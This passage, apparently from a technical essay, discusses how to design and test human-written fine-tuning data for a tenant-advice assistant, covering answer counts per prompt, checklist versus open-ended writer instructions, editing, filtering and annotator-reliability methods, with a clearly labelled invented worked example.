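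Results differ when the total number of answers is fixed. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 problems with one solution each worked about as well as 10 problems with five solutions each. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with nearly the same results from 128 solutions to each of 500 problems as from four solutions to each of 16,000. Both comparisons used mathematics, where practice on one problem may teach methods that work on thousands of others. Learning to answer a question about recovering a deposit is less help in answering one about a broken boiler.

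*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* compared variety in teachers with variety in puzzles, again with a fixed number of solutions. Using twelve machine teachers instead of one raised the share of new puzzles that a model solved within 64 attempts by about 18 points. Increasing the kinds of puzzle in the fine-tuning data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when there were already twelve teachers. So variety in prompts doesn't always matter more than variety in writers. However, the teachers were different models and may have differed in skill as well as approach.

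Ju and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained one model on 100 problems with three varied solutions each and another on 300 problems with one solution each. The two models did about equally well on a single attempt, but the first solved 2.8 percentage points more problems within 16 attempts. The researchers had chosen the 100 problems because their solutions varied, so the choice of problems could explain some of the gain. A tenant normally reads only one answer, so a gain that appears over 16 attempts may not help them.

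Fair comparisons also need the same number of passes through the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training updates, models did better with fewer examples repeated more often. If a developer trains one model on a small set of varied answers 12 times and another on a large set once, a difference between the models may come from the repetition.

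Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, work out when additional answers are worth their cost. Suppose there are N prompts with K answers each. The average loss on these answers is an estimate of the loss on all possible prompts and answers, and its variance is

Vₚ / N + Vₐ / (NK)

Here Vₚ is the variance between prompts and Vₐ is the variance between answers to the same prompt. More answers reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. If a prompt costs Cₚ and an answer costs Cₐ, the best number of answers per prompt for a fixed budget is

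K* = √((Vₐ / Vₚ) × (Cₚ / Cₐ))

Amin and colleagues estimated Vₐ / Vₚ for four datasets. The table shows K* when a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, which can happen when a model generates the answers, and when an answer costs ten times as much as a prompt, which is more plausible when people write them. The last column applies their formula to that second case:

| Dataset | Vₐ / Vₚ | K* with cheap answers | K* with expensive answers |
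|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests: programming | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Gold: instructions | 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Nectar: dialogue | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

A value below 1 means the developer should get one answer per prompt and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. For dialogue, the formula gives barely more than one answer per prompt, even when answers are cheap.

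Amin and colleagues confirmed the formula in a simulation with a fixed budget, but in most of their tests on real language models, they added answers to the same prompts. A second answer per prompt reduced the loss on unseen answers by 10.1% for CodeContests and by 1.3% to 2.6% for the other datasets, but those models also had twice as many answers to learn from.

Another of their experiments compared similar and distinct answers using the same number of training pairs. Training on one answer to one version of each prompt gave a loss of 1.691. Adding three paraphrases of each prompt, each with its own answer, lowered the loss to 1.630 when the four answers were nearly the same and to 1.616 when they were distinct. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without distinct answers. Amin and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, but it is small, and a lower loss on other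 people's answers doesn't necessarily make a model more useful.

The formula treats every answer as an equally good sample, so it can't account for the value of a rare approach that reinforcement learning might later build on. To find such approaches, a developer could ask one writer for two sound ways to recover the deposit. This would probably cost less than hiring a second writer, who might recommend the same letter as the first.

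## Testing by fine-tuning and deciding what to fix

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the checklist or the single sentence will produce a better assistant for tenants. A developer could test this directly by fine-tuning a separate copy of one model on each group's answers and comparing what the copies write. No published experiment appears to have assigned writers to principles or a checklist and then compared models trained on their answers, although companies that train assistants may have run such tests privately.

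### The nearest experiments

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group just wrote questions, and another also had to explain each one. The other two groups went through several rounds of practice, with feedback from experts in one group and from fellow workers in the other. Each group produced about 1,500 questions. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on each set and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy was about the same whichever set it was trained on. The researchers suggest the sets may have been too small to show a difference.

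Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found that models did better on other tasks when first trained on examples written under open-ended instructions. Their annotators read a sentence and wrote new sentences that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. In the baseline version, they could write anything that fitted. In the most constrained version, each new sentence also had to have a different relation to a second, similar sentence. The researchers collected 8,500 examples under each of five versions, fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set, and then trained it further on eight other language tasks. Its average score was 72.2 with the baseline set and between 69.2 and 70.3 with the others, with the most constrained version lowest. XLNet also did best with the baseline set. Bowman and colleagues credit the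 creativity that their "relatively open-ended" prompt encouraged.

That is mild evidence against constraining writers, but the constrained set had no examples of the "neither" relation, which could explain its low score. Many annotators also worked on several versions in turn, though the practice should have helped the later versions rather than the baseline. In both experiments, people wrote short texts for reading tests, not advice.

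### Four sets of training answers

For the tenant instructions, the developer could choose 600 prompts and prepare four sets of answers:

1. Open-ended: 20 writers answer 30 prompts each under the one-sentence instructions.
2. Checklist: 20 other writers, randomly assigned, answer the same 600 prompts under the checklist.
3. Rewritten: an editor puts the open-ended answers into one style without changing the advice.
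4. Single writer: one person from the open-ended group answers all 600 prompts.

Comparing the checklist model with the open-ended model measures the total effect of the instructions but doesn't show whether that effect comes from content, form or errors.

The rewritten and open-ended sets contain the same advice, so any difference between the models trained on them must come from form. As in the SCAR experiments, though, the new style might help because it is clearer or more familiar, not because it is uniform. Rewriting can also make text less familiar. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote training answers for a model that describes images, and the model gave the new versions much lower probabilities. The developer should therefore measure the perplexity of all four sets under the base model. A second rewritten set in a different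 style would also help. If both styles beat the original answers, uniformity is the more likely cause, but if only one does, the improvement probably comes from that style.

The single-writer set removes differences between writers in both advice and form, but that one writer may be better than the rest. To reduce this problem, the developer can pick three people at random from the open-ended group and train a separate model on each person's answers. At 15 minutes per answer, each person would need 150 hours. If these models did better on average than the one trained on the rewritten answers, the likely cause would be differences in advice between the 20 writers, because the form is fairly uniform in both cases.

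All the models need the same amount of training text, because length alone can decide the result. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* compared a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest answers from a set of 52,000 with a model fine-tuned on the whole set. The first model won more than 70% of comparisons according to each of two judge models. If checklist answers average 300 tokens and open-ended ones 250, then 500 checklist answers contain as much text as 600 open-ended ones. Dropping 100 of 600 checklist answers at random equalises the tokens but not the prompts, so the developer should train on both the full and the reduced set and see whether the conclusion changes.

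Training results also vary by chance, for example with the order of the examples. Bowman and colleagues trained three times per set, and *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) used ten runs. But repeating a run on identical data doesn't test whether 20 other writers would have produced the same result. A better use of five runs is to leave out a different group of four of the 20 writers each time.

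### Readers and scoring lists

Scoring the models' answers against the checklist would almost certainly favor the checklist model, because models learn to satisfy lists quite easily. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 900 examples with expert-written criteria raised the share of criteria that a small model met on new tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. Those criteria were specific to each task, so meeting them was presumably useful, whereas meeting the tenant checklist shows only that the model has learned to write 200 words with steps, a caveat and a summary.

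The developer also needs readers who don't know which model wrote which answer. Ideally, each reader compares two answers to a real question of their own, because a tenant who has already sent two letters will notice when an answer advises sending a letter. But the developer can't expect these readers to spot a wrong deadline, so a specialist should check the same answers for errors.

### A worked result

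Suppose 600 people each submit a question and compare answers from two models. These are invented results:

| Model trained on | Readers who prefer it to the open-ended model | Checklist requirements met | Answers that omit something the user needs | Answers with another fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers | – | 41% | 16% | 8% |
| Checklist answers | 45% | 93% | 6% | 15% |
| Rewritten answers | 57% | 44% | 16% | 8% |
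| One writer's answers (average of three) | 53% | 40% | 15% | 9% |

On the scoring list, the checklist model is far ahead, but readers slightly prefer the open-ended model. With 600 readers, each preference figure has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. The five runs show how much the choice of writers adds. Any two of them share 12 writers, so their results are too similar to use the ordinary formula. A method called the *jackknife* corrects for this. With g runs, where rᵢ is the result of run i and r̄ is their average, the standard error is

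SE = √( (g − 1)/g · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

If the rewritten model's figures in the five runs are 56, 56, 57, 58 and 58, the squared differences from the average add up to 4, and the standard error is 1.8. If the checklist model's figures are 42, 44, 45, 46 and 48, the sum is 20 and the standard error is 4.0. Combining these standard errors with the error from the questions gives rough 95% intervals of 52% to 62% for the rewritten model and 36% to 54% for the checklist model. Readers probably prefer the rewritten model to the open-ended one, but they may not care whether the model learned from the checklist.

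The three single-writer models scored 44%, 52% and 63%. This range is too wide for their average of 53% to show whether mixing writers does harm, but it suggests that who writes the examples matters a lot.

The developer should base the decision on the fault rates, assuming their differences also hold up across the five runs. The checklist cut omissions from 16% to 6% but raised other faults from about 8% to 15%, and rewriting changed neither rate. The developer should therefore keep the requirements about content, drop the rules on length, steps and summaries, and have an editor make the form more uniform. Before using this plan for the whole project, they should collect a fifth set of answers and run the test again. If other faults fall back to about 8% and omissions stay near 6%, the plan works. If other faults stay at 15%, the content requirements are probably causing them.

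### Requiring content and leaving form open

Mixed instructions for the tenant prompt and others like it might read:

- Say what the user can claim, when the claim expires, what to do next, and what to do if the other side refuses.
- Leave out anything that doesn't apply or that the user has already done.
- If the answer depends on where the user lives, say so or ask.
- Choose the length and layout that suit the question.

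The summary experiments support the first line, since requiring certain content led people to include more of the same facts. Nangia and colleagues provide some further support by comparing their four new sets of questions with two earlier datasets, whose writers had to ask about particular things, such as the order or causes of events. The earlier questions were harder for models than any of the new sets, and the researchers conclude that slightly constraining a task can help. But the earlier datasets also used different passages, so the constraints may not fully explain the difference.

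Studies of models judging answers have found mixed results from using detailed criteria. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare pairs of answers under various instructions, then trained another model on the resulting preferences. Adding fine-grained guidelines to otherwise identical instructions lowered the trained model's average score from 41.23 to 40.33. The best result, 43.45, came from simply asking the judge to score one answer at a time. The researchers suspect that checklists narrowed what the judge considered. By contrast, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on rewarding a model for meeting a separate checklist derived from each user's instruction. A list drawn from the user's request is less likely to demand things the user doesn't need. This supports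 the second line of the mixed instructions, but neither study involved people writing answers.

### Calibrating the writers

Another remedy is to have several writers answer the same few prompts, compare their answers, and discuss which differences matter. If Anna and Ben disagree about the last month's rent, they can look up the rule. If they disagree about whether to open with sympathy, the developer can decide whether to settle it or leave it to them.

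In a trial by Nangia and colleagues, workers who received expert feedback wrote questions that were harder for models but still answerable. Workers first took quizzes that spelled out the criteria for a good question, then wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, experts graded the work, sent feedback, and let the top 80% continue. Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. On questions that people answered unanimously, RoBERTa trailed people by 13.9 points when these workers had written the questions, and by 7.0 points when workers with no training had written them.

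Feedback from fellow workers was less effective, probably because they judged less consistently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for their grades and 0.65 for the experts'. This suggests that a specialist should lead the discussion instead of the writers settling it by vote. Without a specialist, the writers might also agree on a common myth and all make the same error instead of independent ones.

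If the developer discards the practice work, expert training more than doubles the cost per question, from $1.75 to $3.76, not counting the experts' time. The trial also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of selection, because weaker workers had to leave. Better writers may still use formulas. About 15% of the questions in the expert-trained group were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% in the untrained group.

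A discussion helps only the people who attend it, unless someone records the decisions. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that guidelines are deficient if annotators need training to understand them, and that revisions should capture what the training taught. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) tests a procedure for revising guidelines in response to observed discrepancies. Both studies used language models as annotators, but written decisions would also help new writers, who weren't at the discussion either.

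### Editing and filtering

An editor can give the answers a uniform form after the writers have finished, so the writers don't have to fit their advice into a template. Zhou and colleagues did some of this by hand for *LIMA*, and Li and colleagues did it by machine in their experiments. The gain from the machine rewriting largely disappeared with 10,000 programming questions, so editing seems most worthwhile for a small dataset.

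Editing is also slow. At 10 minutes per answer, 13,000 answers would take about 2,170 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A language model could do it faster, but someone would have to check that it hadn't changed deadlines or added facts. In either case, the same editor works on every answer, so the editor's mistaken belief can introduce the same error into many answers.

Giving writers text to edit has less in its favour. When Bowman and colleagues pre-filled the text boxes with a sentence for annotators to change, the work took about as long as before. The examples had fewer word patterns that gave away the label, but models trained on them were no better.

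Filtering by style means collecting more answers than necessary and keeping those that match. Li and colleagues, for example, rank answers by consistency and quality. Filtering suits a developer who already has a large dataset. A developer who pays people to write answers and keeps only half of them pays twice as much for each one kept. A filter can also remove answers that depart from the usual form for a good reason, such as a three-sentence reply to a quick question. Filtering within each type of prompt would reduce that risk.

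### Learning which annotators to trust

If the training data record who wrote each answer, the model can in principle learn to trust some people more than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks in which annotators choose one of K labels. They assume that annotator i either gives the label the model would predict or guesses at random:

P(y | x, i) = βᵢ p(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

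Here p(y | x) is the model's probability for label y, and βᵢ is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reliabilities and the model's weights together to maximize the probability of the observed labels, without using the correct ones. An annotator whose labels often conflict with what the model learns from the other annotators ends up with a low β.

For example, suppose there are three labels and an annotator picks one to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05. If β is 0.9, the formula gives 0.045 + 0.033 = 0.078. The first term is 57% of this total, so the label changes the model 57% as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning. If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.005 out of 0.305, so the label has less than 2% of its usual influence.

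Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which real annotators of uneven quality had labelled personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. The method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The average gain was 4.2 points when each item had one label and 1.6 when the model saw every annotator's label. The researchers had picked the annotators who agreed least and most with the correct labels, so an ordinary project would probably gain less. The method brought essentially no gain on a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were about equally reliable.

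REALM can work even when most labels are wrong. In one simulation, two of three annotators chose the wrong one of two answers 90% of the time. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 76% with REALM. Presumably the pretrained model was already more likely to give the right answers, which exposed the unreliable annotators. That might not be true for a question about an obscure tenancy deadline.

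REALM can't be applied to demonstrations as it stands. It treats a careless annotator as picking at random from a fixed set of K labels, and there is no fixed set of possible replies to the tenant. Ghiasvand and colleagues list free text as a limitation, and their largest model had only 780 million parameters.

A developer could instead use reviewers' verdicts to decide whose answers to drop, but would need many verdicts per writer. If reviewers reject 3 of a writer's 12 answers, the writer's true rejection rate could be from about 5% to 57%.

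### Learning each writer's habits

Chen and colleagues studied data closer to demonstrations, because their annotators explained each label in their own words. They wanted models to imitate each annotator rather than find the most reliable annotator. Annotators differed consistently in how long their explanations were and how often they used words such as "may". These differences were larger than those that remained after the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item, so they weren't due to chance. But a single explanation mostly reflects the item it is about, which is why the classifier described earlier did so much better with groups of explanations.

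The researchers then trained a separate adapter for each of four annotators and used a classifier to identify which annotator the model was meant to imitate from groups of its outputs. On one dataset, the classifier gave the right annotator an average probability of 0.85 when the outputs came from a fine-tuned Qwen3 model. The average was 0.49 for the best method without training, which put a written profile of the annotator and examples of their work in the prompt. The fine-tuned model also chose the same label as the annotator 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the prompting method.

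They next trained the model to prefer the target person's explanation to another annotator's explanation for the same label. This raised the probability slightly, to 0.87. A judge model that saw one output at a time still matched it to the right person out of four only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. On a second dataset, the judge was right 56% of the time.

So models can learn a writer's habits, but the cheapest way to teach them, training one shared model and telling it each annotator's ID, may not work well. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the model's outputs for different annotators were much harder to tell apart than with separate adapters. They also had hundreds of examples per annotator, while the writers in the test above have 30 each. A model that sounds like a particular writer isn't necessarily useful, so the developer would still need reviewers to find out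 whose answers to request.

Describing how an answer is written may be more practical than naming its writer, because answers by many people can share a description such as "brief, informal, no list". *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control* (2025) added such information to clinical training examples. The average score on several measures of wording and factual content rose from 0.363 to 0.399 with style guidelines and to 0.420 with writing instructions. Springer and colleagues apply a similar idea when they use tags to preserve variety. A developer who has already paid for both sets of tenant answers could label each answer with the instructions its writer followed and train on all of them.

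### From measurements to remedies

The table below combines the measurements from the writing experiment, the review and the fine-tuning test. Several rows can apply at once. The developer should fix errors before style, because improving the style of wrong advice is of little use.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low content agreement, and many answers omit something users need | Writers don't know what to cover | Require that content and leave form open |
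| Low content agreement, but few faults | Several good answers exist | Leave the instructions alone and pay for new prompts |
| High content agreement, with the same fault in most answers to a prompt | A shared error | Correct the instructions or the myth, then rewrite the affected answers |
| Faults concentrated in a few writers | Unequal skill or care | Give expert feedback, then drop those who don't improve |
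| One writer's repeated answers differ as much as two writers' answers | Undecided questions, not stable habits | Discuss shared samples and write down the decisions |
| Length or tone varies by writer, and the rewritten set trains a better model | Uneven style | Have one editor revise, or filter by style if there are answers to spare |
| Length or tone varies by writer, but the rewritten set trains no better model | Harmless habits | Save the cost of editing |
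| Answers to different prompts become more alike, and length no longer depends on the prompt | A template | Remove requirements about form |
| The checklist model wins on the scoring list but not with readers | Requirements that users don't value | Drop those requirements and test again |
| Distinct styles that suit different users, with hundreds of examples of each | Useful variety | Label the style of each answer during training |
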